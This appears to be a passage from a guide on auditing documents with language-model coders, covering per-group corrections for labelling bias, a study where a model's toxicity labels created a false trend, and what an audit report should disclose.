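A single correction can mislead when the auditor compares groups. Suppose half the policies are in Arabic and half in English, and the model's pass rate is 25 points too low for the Arabic ones and 5 points too low for the English ones. An overall correction of 15 points is right for the total, but applying it to each group leaves the Arabic result 10 points too low and makes the English result 10 points too high. Coding more policies won't fix this. Mozer solves it by calculating a separate correction for each group, which requires enough human answers in each.

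Errors like these can create a false trend. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that people had already rated. Haiku wrongly flagged as toxic 12% of the harmless comments with no words such as "you", and 51% of those with four or more. Replies deep in a discussion address other people more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels. It fell by 0.12 points according to the human labels.

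Such an error would be possible even with high agreement. Yue and Vance calculate that labels from a model with a kappa of 0.9 could still show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. In their tests, human labels for a thousand well-chosen comments were enough to rule out Haiku's trend.

### Why the correction can't settle single verdicts

In the example, people passed 34 of the 160 sampled policies that the model had failed, or about 21%. About 340 of all 1,600 policies that the model failed should therefore pass. Similarly, about 40 of its 400 passes should be fails. The difference is 300 policies, which is the 15-point correction. But the calculation doesn't show which policies the model got wrong, apart from the few in the sample.

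A regulator could use the corrected total to report how common a problem is, but not to fine a company whose policy the model marked as failing. A person would have to read that policy first. If most of the 34 restrictive disagreements have the same cause, such as an unnecessary qualifier, it makes more sense to fix the question and run the audit again with a new random sample.

### What an audit report should disclose

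Several recent guides list what researchers should report when a model codes their data. The list in *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) includes the prompt and the reasons for it, the exact model, its settings and how people produced the answers used to check the model. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) accepts that listing every prompt tried is unrealistic, so it asks researchers to explain how they reached the final one, what they changed and how the changes affected the results. It also requires them to publish the codebook and report any changes to it.

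For an audit, the report should include:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | Every question, answer option and instruction, in the original language |
| Model and settings | The full version name, dates of the runs, reasoning effort, other settings and number of repeats |
| Documents | How the auditor collected them and extracted the text, and which ones failed to load |
| Coding rules | The codebook, later changes to it, and any rule the coders had but the model did not |
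| Variants tried | The result for each wording, which one the auditor chose in advance, and how many answers changed |
| Human check | How the auditor drew the sample, whether coders saw the model's answers, how often they agreed at first, and who settled disputes |
| Disagreements | Restrictive and permissive counts for each question, with the causes if known |
| Totals | The model's count, the corrected estimate and its margin of error |

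Default settings belong in the report too. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that providers can change them, so the same prompt may later give different answers. It recommends saving every prompt and response. For ongoing audits, Camuffo and colleagues suggest rerunning a fixed set of documents whenever the model version changes.

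Auditors should report the direction of disagreements even if they report kappa. In the example, a reader can recalculate the correction and its margin of error from the counts alone: 34 restrictive and 4 permissive disagreements among 200 policies.
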